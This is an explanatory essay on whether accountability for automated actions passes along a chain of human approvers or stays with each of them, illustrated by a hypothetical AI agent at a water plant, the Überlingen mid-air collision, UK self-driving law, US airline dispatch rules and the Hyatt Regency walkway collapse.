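# Concurrent and transferred accountability in layered human oversight of automated systems

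## What accountability means when several people approve an automated action

Before letting an automated system act, organisations usually require human approval, often from several people. One person approves the system for use, another approves what it plans to do, and an operator approves single actions or supervises the system while it runs. If the outcome is bad, accountability can be transferred or concurrent. Under transferred accountability, each approval passes accountability to the next person, so only the person who acted last has to answer for the outcome. Under concurrent accountability, everyone who approved remains fully accountable for their own approval, whoever approved or acted afterwards.

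The choice between concurrent and transferred accountability is older than AI. Aviation, structural engineering, nuclear power and spaceflight all rely on people who approve one another's work. AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision, have made the choice pressing again. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reviewing every step an agent takes would mean giving up the autonomy that was the reason for using it. So people approve larger pieces of work earlier, and several approvals end up covering the same action.

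### A wrong dose at a water plant

In a hypothetical water plant, an AI agent adjusts chlorine dosing. The engineering director approved the system for use, the shift supervisor approved the agent's plan for the day, and the control-room operator approves each command before it reaches the pumps. A wrong dose goes out after all three approve, though any of them could have refused.

The case leaves open why the dose was wrong. The director may have accepted a sensor that nobody had tested properly, the day's plan may have allowed too wide a range, or the operator may have approved an absurd number on her screen.

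Each of the three is an approving layer, a person or body whose consent the plant needs before it deploys the system, or before the system carries out a plan or a single action. The operator is the layer closest to the action. The three layers approve different things, which is easy to forget when all three signatures are in one file. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating a system's recommendation, its decision and its execution. Approvals need to be distinguished just as carefully, because consenting to a system, as the director did, is very different from consenting to this dose on this afternoon.

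Agents have made the supervisor's layer more common. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on large language models, starts from the fact that an agent may complete an action before a person can review it. The person instead authorises a budget of permitted actions in advance, much as a supervisor does when approving a plan for the day.

### An actor who must answer and a forum that may ask

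Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to ask the actor for an explanation. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences if the forum finds the answer inadequate.

A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a professional body. Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because without it the actor is only passing on information, but he interprets "consequences" broadly. Having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can count, as can an ombudsman's report that leaves it to parliament to act. If the plant publishes its dosing log but no one in particular may question anyone about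 it, publication makes the plant transparent without making anyone accountable.

Lindberg thinks that defining accountability in terms of actors and forums restates an old idea in new words and blurs the line between accountability and other limits on an actor's power. He also counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of the word in the literature. His complaint has some force as a criticism of scholarship, but the definition is useful for a chain of approvals because anyone who uses it must name both the actor and the forum. It also separates accountability as a relation from accountability as a personal quality. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls the first a mechanism and the second a virtue, and only the mechanism is at issue here. The director may be a conscientious engineer and still be accountable to no one if no one is entitled to question her.

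The AI agent cannot currently be held accountable, so only the three people can answer for the action. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) uses much the same definition of accountability and concludes that too often people cannot question today's AI or discuss its conduct with it, let alone sanction it. AI systems have become better at producing explanations, but explanation is only the first part of accountability. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that no one can currently dismiss an AI system, revoke its licence or obtain compensation from it.

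People who approve an automated action may face more than one forum. Bovens observes that people in the middle of a hierarchy are both actor and forum. The supervisor questions the operator, then has to explain herself to the director, who faces the regulator. So the claim that the operator "took over accountability" is incomplete without *to whom*. The three colleagues may agree among themselves that the operator answers for every dose, but the regulator is not part of that agreement and may go on asking the director.

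### Control, authority, blame and liability

Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Orders, budgets and rules also influence what people do, but they work without anyone having to explain their actions. An operator exercises control when she decides whether to stop a pump, and gives an account when she later explains that decision to the regulator.

Authority is the right to decide, which for an approver is mainly the right to refuse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers organisations a template for documenting human oversight, with separate entries for an overseer's authority (such as the power to halt the system) and responsibility (the tasks the overseer must perform). The paper warns that poorly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". The water-plant case avoids this problem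 by assuming that each of the three could have refused. Real approvers may be able to refuse but lack the time to find out whether they should.

A person who is accountable for an outcome owes an answer for it, and blame may or may not follow. Baum and colleagues set out the replies open to such a person. The operator may justify her approval by arguing that she did nothing wrong, because the dose was right given all the information the plant had. She may instead offer an excuse, admitting that the dose was wrong but arguing that she is not to blame because she could not reasonably have known that the sensor had failed. She may also deny that the command caused the harm, or argue that her role did not require her to guard against that kind of harm. Even if her answer is a good one, she still owed it.

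Liability is the legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A court could order the company that owns the plant to compensate its customers, while the operator pays nothing but still has to explain herself. Baum and colleagues treat who must compensate as a separate question, which their account of answering does not settle.

### The duty before and the answer after

Accountability in Bovens's sense is backward-looking. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* takes the same position, even for forums that monitor conduct as it happens. Before the event, the approvers had duties, which philosophers call forward-looking responsibility. The director had to check that the system was fit for this plant, the supervisor that the plan was safe for this day, and the operator that the command made sense at this moment. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* counts accountability,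 blameworthiness and liability as backward-looking responsibility.

Baum and colleagues, following the philosopher R. A. Duff, hold that what a person must answer for depends on what she had a duty to guard against. The director must therefore answer for letting this system into the plant and for how she tested it, but not for each key the operator pressed.

If the director tested the system flawlessly and nobody could have foreseen the failure, then on the philosopher David Shoemaker's view she does not owe an answer for it. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm only if it reflects her judgement, and that she has nothing to explain if she had no opportunity in the situation to respond to the reasons against her conduct. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by one of their number, Maximilian Kiener, who argues that earlier opportunities also count. The director had no chance to catch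 this particular failure, but she did have an earlier chance to take precautions against failures of this type, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the same reasons. She therefore owes an account, though it may well justify her conduct completely.

That seems the better view for someone who put a machine in charge of drinking water. However, Baum and colleagues built their argument for one person supervising her own agents, and they say it needs further work before it extends to several people who share the oversight.

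Sharing accountability brings what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that no one seems answerable for it. Thompson (2017) writes in *Designing Responsibility* that "the profusion of agents obscures the location of agency", though he rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. Bovens describes decisions that cross many desks, shaped by people who have often left before anyone can see that a rule worked badly. At the water plant, the three approvers share the outcome with the company that built the agent, the technician who calibrated the sensor and the manager who decided how many operators to put on a shift. Software can make contributions even harder to trace. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records which agent called an outside service but omits the agent that had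 handed it the task. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template on a hiring system, they found a risk of diffused responsibility even between two designated overseers.

### Two models and three questions

Three questions pin down which model an organisation is using.

| Question | Transferred accountability | Concurrent accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approver still owe an answer after a later approval? | No. The later approval releases her. | Yes, for her own approval. |
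| Can the operator answer by pointing upward? | No. The people above her no longer hold the duty. | No. She may bring others into the inquiry, but she still has to explain her own approval. |
| Does naming one accountable person clear the others? | Yes. | No. |

Under the transferred model, only the operator is accountable for the wrong dose. The supervisor's approval of the plan released the director, and the operator's approval of the command released the supervisor. This has a real advantage, because the regulator knows at once whom to ask. But if the fault lay in the sensor, the regulator is questioning the person who knows least about how the plant came to accept the sensor.

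Under the concurrent model, the regulator asks the director why they accepted this sensor, the supervisor why they allowed so wide a range, and the operator why they let this number through. Each owes a full answer, however good the others' answers are. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) includes a related formal requirement that at least *k* agents be responsible whenever harm occurs. It bases responsibility on control over the steps of a decision, so its notion is narrower than accountability to a forum. Applied loosely to the water plant, *k* is three under the concurrent model and one under the transferred model.

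Under both models, an operator cannot avoid answering for her approval by pointing to a superior's. People who dislike the concurrent model sometimes suppose that keeping the director answerable lets the operator off. That would be true under what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, in which the highest official takes all the blame before outside forums and the rank and file take none. Under concurrent accountability, the operator can say that the director had certified the sensor, and this may be an excellent excuse, but she must still answer. Concurrent accountability also differs from what Bovens calls the collective strategy, in which a forum may pick any member of an organisation and hold that person accountable for the whole. An approver is accountable because she approved, so a mechanic at the plant who approved nothing owes no answer as an approver.

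### Handover and transfer by default

Accountability should sometimes pass from one person to another. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Principles for handover* (2019) defines clinical handover as the transfer of professional responsibility and accountability for some or all of a patient's care to another person or group, temporarily or permanently. The same commission's *Communication at clinical handover* sets out what this takes: the hospital prepares and schedules the handover, the relevant clinicians take part and have the relevant information, and everyone knows how accountability is transferred. A handover, then, is a transfer at a defined moment that the receiving person knows about and accepts.

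The water plant has such handovers at the change of shift, when one supervisor briefs the next, who takes over. The outgoing supervisor's duty ends then, though she still answers for what she did before, including a careless briefing. The two supervisors divide the time between them, whereas the director, the supervisor and the operator all approved something that led to the same dose. If the operator's approval released the director, the operator would have taken on the director's duty to test the sensor in addition to her own duty to check the command.

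To show that accountability passed to the operator, someone would have to name the moment when she learned of the duty and accepted it, and probably no one can. According to *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of AI agents, a reviewer who receives a decision from an agent needs the evidence, the proposed action, the remaining uncertainty, and the authority to pause or reject. An operator with a dose and two buttons on her screen has perhaps half of this, and no information about how the plant tested its sensors. If she still ends up as the only person who must answer for the outcome, accountability has transferred to her by default, although nobody defined a handover and she did not accept one. She then risks becoming what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control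 over it.

Both routes leave one person accountable, so an organisation chart will not show which one a plant has used. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls it "too simple" to hold whoever presses the final button responsible for everything the system does, and warns that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process can create an illusion of accountability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a contractual safeguard against silent transfer in long chains of AI agents that pass tasks to one another. At set points, called liability firebreaks, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for a new transfer of authority. This assumes that a person or company stands behind the agent and can pay, since the agent cannot.

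## Transferred accountability: handovers that leave one person answerable at a time

The way air traffic controllers hand aircraft to one another is a good example of the transferred model. Annex 11 to the Chicago Convention, which sets out the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) standards for air traffic services, allows only one control unit to control a flight at any time. Neighbouring units agree on a point or a time at which control passes. Before the transfer, the unit giving up control sends the next unit the relevant parts of the flight plan and anything else that unit needs to know. Control passes only if the next unit consents, although two units may agree in advance to treat silence as consent.

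Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, timed one such transfer to the second in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona was under Munich's control. At 21:29:54 UTC, Munich instructed the crew to switch to Zurich's radio frequency. The crew called Zurich 17 seconds later. At 21:30:33 Zurich assigned the aircraft a transponder code, which identifies it on radar, and the crew acknowledged the code six seconds later. By the end of this 45-second exchange, the duty to keep the Tupolev apart from other aircraft had passed from Munich to Zurich. Like the outgoing supervisor at the water plant, Munich remained answerable only for what it had done before the transfer.

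Pilots hand over the controls in much the same way. At 21:34:30 the copilot of a Boeing 757 cargo flight in the same airspace gave control to his captain so he could go to the lavatory, and a second later the captain confirmed taking over. About a minute later, the two aircraft collided. The BFU listed neither handover among the causes of the collision, in which a controller and a machine had given conflicting instructions.

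### When an automated advisory overrides the controller

Airliners carry collision-avoidance equipment in case a controller fails to keep aircraft apart. ICAO generally calls this equipment ACAS, and the version on both aircraft that night was TCAS. ICAO's *ACAS PROVISIONS AND OPERATIONAL PROCEDURES* (2002), a letter to its member states, explains how it works. The equipment queries the transponders of other aircraft within about 14 nautical miles and estimates how soon each will come closest. It first gives the crew a traffic advisory, which warns them of a nearby aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", 15 to 35 seconds before the projected closest approach. When both aircraft carry the equipment, the two systems coordinate to give complementary advisories. A crew that ignores its advisory loses this protection and limits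 what the other aircraft's system can do.

A crew can therefore receive opposite instructions from the controller and the machine. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a rule of the air published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even against the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. They notify the controller as soon as their workload allows, and from then on the controller may not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilots report that they are clear of the conflict.

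The rule also suspends the controller's responsibility for separation. Once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, or a pilot reports one, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from any other that the manoeuvre directly affects. The responsibility resumes when the controller acknowledges a report that the aircraft has returned to its clearance. It also resumes if the controller acknowledges that the aircraft is returning and issues a different clearance, and the crew acknowledges that clearance. ICAO's worldwide procedures for air traffic management have a corresponding rule (Doc 4444, provision 15.7.3.3).

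So a controller can lose this responsibility without knowing it, but can regain it only by his own acknowledgement. This seems right, because it is unfair to give someone a duty he has not heard of, but not to relieve him of one. But until the pilot finds time to report, a controller may keep issuing instructions to an aircraft whose separation is no longer his responsibility.

The legal services of Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic management organisation, and DFS, the German air navigation service, explain the release in the two organisations' *TCAS RA Display to Controllers*. On their account, a controller is legally responsible for separation because pilots rely on him, so he cannot be liable while a pilot relies on TCAS instead. The lawyers have reservations about the word "affected" in the rule. An aircraft that climbs to follow its advisory may come close to a third aircraft whose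 own equipment has not yet issued one. On one reading, the rule also releases the controller from separating the third aircraft, which would leave its crew with neither a controller nor an advisory. The lawyers would limit the release to aircraft that have advisories of their own.

The advisory gives the pilots no new duty to avoid a collision. ICAO's letter quotes the rules of the air, under which nothing relieves the captain of responsibility for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. The advisory rule therefore suspends the controller's duty but leaves the captain's unchanged. EUROCONTROL and DFS describe the legal responsibility of pilots and controllers as "often concurrent", which makes aviation an imperfect example of pure transfer.

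### The collision over Überlingen

The rule was much less clear in 2002. Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, the Boeing heading north and the Tupolev west. Zurich had two controllers on the night shift, and one had gone to rest. The case study *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* describes the conditions the other worked under. Maintenance had put the radar into a fallback mode, which raised the minimum distance between aircraft from five to seven nautical miles. The visual conflict alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, was off, and he did not remember that it was. He was also handling a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen, from another workstation and on another frequency, and a technical defect kept him from contacting the airport.

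The BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

| Time (UTC) | Zurich controller | Tupolev Tu-154 | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | – | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | Begins instructing the Tupolev to descend quickly | Captain asks the pilot flying to descend | – |
| 21:34:56 | – | Descent begins; resolution advisory: climb | Resolution advisory: descend; crew complies |
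| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction to descend | Acknowledges it and continues down | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | – | Descending | Advisory: increase descent |
| 21:35:19 | Does not hear the Boeing's call | Descending | Reports "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | – | Advisory: increase climb; continues down | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | – | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

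A copilot on the Tupolev who had no official function on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying then pulled back on the control column, and the rate of descent stopped increasing. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot soon pushed the column forward again. Flight International reported that the controller also told the crew the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, when it was at about ten o'clock.

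The airline's documents named the pilot in the left-hand seat as commander of the Tupolev, while the Russian aviation ministry's named the instructor in the right-hand seat, who was supervising him. The BFU decided that the instructor was the commander.

The BFU identified two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to ensure the required separation, and the Tupolev's crew followed his instruction rather than the TCAS advisory. It also found systemic causes. The rules on TCAS from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. Management at Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, had not ensured that controllers staffed every open workstation at night, and for years it had tolerated one controller working while the other rested. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision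 avoids criticism*, the report criticised Skyguide more widely than anyone else, and the company accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

ICAO had already told crews to follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instruction, but it had done so in the wrong place, its 1997 guidance for pilot training. The Tupolev's operations manual forbade manoeuvres against an advisory, yet it also called air traffic control "the main and major condition of collision avoidance" and described TCAS as an additional instrument. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two large aircraft with the same kind of equipment nearly collided over Japan and people on board were injured.

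Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller says before, during or after them. SERA.11014 now gives advisories that precedence. Eurocontrol's technical reason, as reported by FlightGlobal, is that a controller's radar gives slower and less accurate updates than TCAS. ICAO adds in its letter that the controller may not know about the advisory. The crew knows about both instructions, so it makes sense to address the rule to them.

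The BFU had no mandate to assign blame, but the Swiss courts did. In September 2007 a court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. Three managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth employee received a fine. The court acquitted four others. The controller never stood trial because a man whose wife and two children had died in the crash killed him in 2004. We therefore don't know whether a court would have convicted him as well, but the verdict shows that his presence at the radio that night did not relieve others of liability for the negligence that had helped to put him in that position.

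### Two commands and two accountable parties

The danger at Überlingen came from two simultaneous commands about one manoeuvre, with no settled rule about which to obey. To remove it, the authorities had to decide whose instruction the pilot follows, but they could still hold more than one person accountable for the outcome. The convicted Skyguide employees were giving the Tupolev's crew no instructions, so holding them accountable for what they had done earlier could not have confused anyone in the cockpit. In the joint dispatch of airline flights, too, two people answer for one decision without any doubt about who is flying the aircraft.

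Under today's rule, the times in the table show that the controller's responsibility for separating the two aircraft would have ended at about 21:34:58, when the Boeing's crew began to follow their advisory. He would not have known this when he repeated his instruction to the Tupolev at 21:35:03. He also would not have been breaking the ban on interfering, since neither crew had yet reported an advisory. Releasing him from accountability would not have saved anyone, but the rule of precedence probably would have if the Tupolev's crew had followed it and climbed.

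A reasonable reply is that accountability affects what people do beforehand. A controller who expects to answer for a collision has a strong reason to keep giving instructions. If he remains fully accountable for separation during an advisory, he may interfere when he should keep quiet.

I think the reply shows that the controller's duty has to change, but not that his accountability has to end. EUROCONTROL and DFS make this distinction. A duty can be to refrain from something, and the controller is legally responsible for obeying the ban on new instructions just as he is normally responsible for giving them. During an advisory, he can answer for not interfering and the pilot for following it, so both are accountable even though only one instruction counts.

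### Handing a car back to its driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out a transfer between machine and person for self-driving cars. Someone who sits in position to drive an authorised car while it drives itself is the "user-in-charge". She commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as running a red light. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, has general responsibility for keeping the car capable of driving itself safely and legally. The government may suspend the car's authorisation if the car commits a traffic infraction.

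When the system needs the person in charge to drive, it issues a transition demand, which starts a period for taking over. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* obliges the government, so far as is reasonably practicable, to set requirements for this period. Anyone who might legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand. The period must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely and legally until it ends. The car must then alert the person that time is up and deal safely with the situation if they have not taken over.

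Her immunity ends with the transition period, even if she has not touched the wheel. Two provisions soften this rule. She keeps her immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her not taking over. If she does take over, she is not answerable for the consequences of something the car did earlier, such as steering towards a collision, provided that her own driving meets the standard of a careful and competent driver.

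She still answers for her own conduct. She commits an offence if she uses a car whose dangerous state would have been obvious to a careful user when the system took over the driving. The immunity also does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that she chooses to leave.

All this depends on knowing who was driving and when. A defendant who claims the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that no transition period had run out. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accordingly treats insurers' access to vehicle data as one of the most significant open issues. A driver may also wrongly believe that she has been relieved of a duty. From 7 January 2027, sellers may not market a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless it is officially recognised as such. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving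 Regime* (2026) links the restriction to concern that drivers misunderstand their responsibilities.

As of late 2026, the immunity does not yet protect anyone. The Act became law in May 2024, but the government cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and without an authorised vehicle there is no user-in-charge. The consultation on the draft statement ran until 9 September 2026, and Parliament still has to approve the final version, as techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* notes. Some other parts of the Act are already in force, including most of the provisions on permits for automated taxi and bus services, which took effect on 15 May 2026. The Department for Transport expects the full Act to apply from the second half of 2027.

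### The case for transfer and the conditions for a fair one

The most obvious argument for transferring accountability is that it makes clear who is accountable. EUROCONTROL and DFS report that courts increasingly hold controllers liable for negligence whether or not the duty appears in their manual. Controllers therefore need a rule that states when their duty ends, so that they don't first learn this in court. Clarity also helps before an accident, because people who know that a task is theirs do not wait for a colleague to do it. Economists make a related argument about the incentives of a single accountable person.

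Some decisions also have to be made quickly. A resolution advisory leaves the crew 15 to 35 seconds, which is too little time to confer. But this is only a reason to give one person the last word, and it applies only to urgent decisions. The decision at the water plant was not urgent, because the director had plenty of time to test a sensor.

The best argument for transferring accountability is that it should follow control. Munich control could no longer direct the Tupolev after the crew had changed frequency, so it would be unfair to hold Munich control accountable for where the aircraft went next. The same argument limits which accountability can be transferred. The water-plant operator controls the dose but had no control over the earlier choice of sensor, so the argument gives no reason to transfer accountability for that choice to her.

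A fair transfer therefore needs a defined moment that both sides can identify at the time and others can establish later. The Zurich handover had one, and so does a transition demand. Command of the Tupolev had no such moment, since two sets of documents named different commanders.

The receiver must also accept responsibility. Annex 11 requires the next unit's consent, and under SERA.11014 a controller resumes responsibility only by acknowledging the pilot's report. The Automated Vehicles Act is weaker on this point, because a user-in-charge loses her immunity even if she never responded to the car's request to take over. She arguably accepted in advance by sitting in the driver's seat, but that argument is much more reasonable if she was watching a film than if she has just had a stroke. The Act addresses this problem by requiring the car to cope when she doesn't respond.

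Accepting a handover means little if the receiver lacks information, including about what is not working. The Zurich controller accepted the Tupolev without remembering that his visual alert was off. The BFU later recommended that workstations indicate when the alert has failed or is unavailable, a small change that would give receivers information they need.

Time is a separate condition, because a person can have all the information on a screen and no chance to read it. The Act requires the transition period to be long enough for the person to prepare as well as to take control. The Zurich controller had about four and a half minutes between the Tupolev's first call and his first instruction to descend, which would have been ample if he had not been working at two desks.

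Finally, the receiver must be able to refuse a handover, in practice as well as on paper, because accepting it means nothing if refusal is impossible. Zurich was entitled to decline an aircraft, but that was of little use to a lone controller too busy to see that two aircraft were converging.

If any of these conditions fails, the person who already has the duty should keep it. An outgoing supervisor at the water plant whose replacement has not arrived is still on duty, even if her shift was scheduled to end at six o'clock.

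## Concurrent accountability: joint signatures and duties that cannot be passed on

Before an airliner leaves the gate on a scheduled US flight, the captain and an aircraft dispatcher must agree that the flight is safe. The dispatcher is a certificated specialist on the ground who plans flights and then monitors them. Section 121.533 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations, *Responsibility for operational control*, makes the two jointly responsible for planning the flight, delaying it and releasing it for departure. The dispatcher's approval relieves neither of them of responsibility, whereas an air traffic controller who hands an aircraft to a colleague no longer has to keep it apart from others.

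The captain and the dispatcher record their agreement in a dispatch release, a legal document that sets out the conditions for the flight. Section 121.663, *Responsibility for dispatch release* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), allows them to sign "only if they both believe that the flight can be made with safety". Read literally, this means each signature depends on both people's belief. A captain who is happy with the weather may not sign while the dispatcher still doubts it, so either of them can keep the aircraft on the ground.

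Their agreement continues to matter after departure. The FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), guidance for airlines and inspectors, treats the two signatures as agreement to everything in the release and requires both people to consent again to any amendment. If either learns of a hazard on the route, the two should talk and reassess the flight. The airline must therefore have communications that let its dispatch office reach any of its aircraft within four minutes. The FAA makes the two jointly responsible so that they have to coordinate closely and will make fewer wrong decisions. Only experiments, however, can show how many errors a second approver catches.

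The dispatcher can authorise someone else to sign the release for a particular flight, but he may not delegate his authority to dispatch, so the judgement that the flight is safe remains his. On charter flights and other "supplemental operations", the airline's director of operations takes the dispatcher's place. Under Section 121.537, the director may delegate the functions of starting, continuing, diverting and ending a flight, but not the responsibility for them. In practice, a "flight follower" may do all the daily work while the director remains responsible for it.

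The captain and dispatcher share responsibility, but during the flight the captain alone commands the aircraft and is responsible for the safety of everyone on board. The dispatcher has the narrower duties of monitoring the flight, passing on safety information, and cancelling or redispatching the flight if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely. The airline is responsible for operational control throughout.

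Requiring two signatures achieves little if a manager who does not sign can pressure both signatories. The FAA's guidance is also meant to protect them from such pressure. After a fatal accident in January 2000, US accident investigators recommended that the FAA instruct airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule.

### Duties that a contract cannot move

Australian safety law applies a similar principle to almost any workplace. Safe Work Australia, a national policy body, maintains a model act, and Australian governments enact their own versions of it. Under section 14 of the Commonwealth's version, the *Work Health and Safety Act 2011*, no one can transfer a duty to another person. Under section 16, several people can have the same duty at the same time, and each must meet it to the standard the Act requires.

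Under section 16 of the Act, each person with a duty must discharge it to the extent that they have the capacity to influence and control the matter. This includes any control a company would have had without an agreement that gives it up. Safe Work Australia explains that a contract term is invalid if it tries to transfer a duty or reduce the holder's responsibility. Companies may still agree on who does which task, to avoid duplicating work, and they must consult one another about it. The Act also forbids insurance or other indemnity against its penalties.

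Suppose the company that owns the water plant hires a contractor to run the AI agent that controls the chlorine, and their contract makes the contractor solely responsible for safety. Both companies must still ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their work does not put other people's health at risk, including the health of those who drink the water. If the owner could have insisted on a sensor test had it not signed the contract, it is accountable for not insisting, and the contractor is accountable for running the agent on an untested sensor.

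Under the Act, the plant's three approvers do not all have the same duty. An engineering director who is senior enough to count as an officer of the company must exercise due diligence. This includes taking reasonable steps to understand the plant's hazards, to make sure that the company has the resources and processes to control them, and to verify that it uses them. A court can convict her whether or not it has convicted the company. The supervisor and the operator count as workers, who must take reasonable care that their acts and omissions do not harm anyone.

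After a wrong dose, the director would therefore have to show what she did to make sure somebody tested the sensor. The supervisor would have to show that he took reasonable care over the range in the day's plan, and the operator that she took reasonable care over the number on her screen. A failure by one would not excuse the others.

This answers the best argument for transferring accountability, that accountability should follow control. Under the Act, a person's control affects how much she must do, but somebody else's approval does not release her from her duty. An operator with two buttons and no information about the sensor could do little, so she has a good answer to a claim that she breached her duty, while the director could do a great deal. What is "reasonably practicable" also depends on how likely and how serious the harm was, what the person knew or ought to have known, and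 whether the cost of preventing it was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

When several people are accountable at once, they can argue for months after an accident about how much influence each of them had, whereas an air traffic controller who has handed over an aircraft can point to the minute his duty ended. This uncertainty seems worth accepting at a water plant, where nobody has to settle the question before the next command reaches the pumps.

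### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City had three suspended walkways, at the second, third and fourth floors. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. These two walkways fell at about 7.05 pm on 17 July 1981, when the hotel had been open for about a year and some 1,500 to 2,000 people were in the lobby. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186.

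Each walkway rested on hollow steel box beams that ran across it from side to side. Steel rods from the roof passed through the ends of the beams, and a nut and washer on the rod held each beam up from below. In the original design, six long rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beams and down through the second-floor beams, so each nut supported the load of only one walkway.

Havens Steel, the company making the steelwork, had trouble fabricating this and proposed two sets of rods. One set would run from the roof to the fourth-floor beams and the other from there to the second-floor beams, so the lower walkway would hang from the upper one.

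The total load on the rods from the roof stayed the same, but the load on the connections between those rods and the fourth-floor beams doubled. Similarly, if two people are hanging from the same rope and the lower one lets go of it to hold on to the upper one's legs, the rope carries no more than before, but the upper person's grip has to support two people instead of one.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) gives the loads on the walkways' connections in kips, each a force of 1,000 pounds. Under the walkways' nominal weight and the crowd load specified by the building code, the most heavily loaded second-floor connection would carry 20.3 kips and the most heavily loaded fourth-floor connection 40.7. The difference, 20.4 kips, is the fourth-floor walkway's own share.

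| Rod arrangement | Load on a second-floor connection | Load on a fourth-floor connection |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous set, as designed | 20.3 kips | 40.7 − 20.3 = 20.4 kips |
| Two sets, as built | 20.3 kips | 20.4 + 20.3 = 40.7 kips |

The connections could carry nowhere near 40.7 kips. The National Bureau of Standards tested replicas and estimated that the most heavily loaded of the six fourth-floor connections would fail at about 18.2 kips, plus or minus about two. On the evening of the collapse, that connection was carrying up to 21.4 kips. The people on the walkways accounted for at most 2.5 kips of this load. The other 18.9 kips were the weight of the structure itself, so the walkways had barely been able to support their own weight since they were built. The distorted steel suggests that the collapse began at a different connection, on the fourth-floor walkway's middle beam, but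 the failure of any one of the six would have brought down the rest.

The original design was also too weak, with only about 60 percent of the strength the building code required. But no connection would have carried more than about 11.5 kips that evening with continuous rods, and the bureau concluded that the walkways would have stayed up.

### Who approved the connection

Several people approved the new connection, but nobody seems to have calculated whether it was strong enough. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988) traces how this happened. Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm G.C.E. International, put his professional seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, the firm's project engineer, did the work under Gillum's supervision.

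Duncan testified that he had intended Havens to design the connections between the beams and the rods. Engineers often leave connections to the fabricator and indicate this in how they draw them. But Duncan's drawings showed what looked like finished connections and left out load figures that Havens would have needed to design them. Havens reasonably concluded that the engineers had already done the work, so neither side designed the connections.

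When Havens proposed the second set of rods, Duncan approved the change. An architect asked Duncan whether the new arrangement was structurally sound, and he said it was, without having done the calculations. Duncan and Gillum maintained that the conversation was about how the change would look. The Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* also describes the communications between Havens and the engineers in January and February 1979 as disputed.

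Havens then produced its shop drawings, which show in detail how a fabricator should make the steelwork, and sent them for approval. A technician at G.C.E. checked the sizes and materials and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan replied that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He did not examine the fourth-floor connection or work out how its parts would look when assembled, although the firm's procedures called for a detailed check of such connections. The contractor, the structural engineers and the architect all stamped the drawings to show that they had reviewed them.

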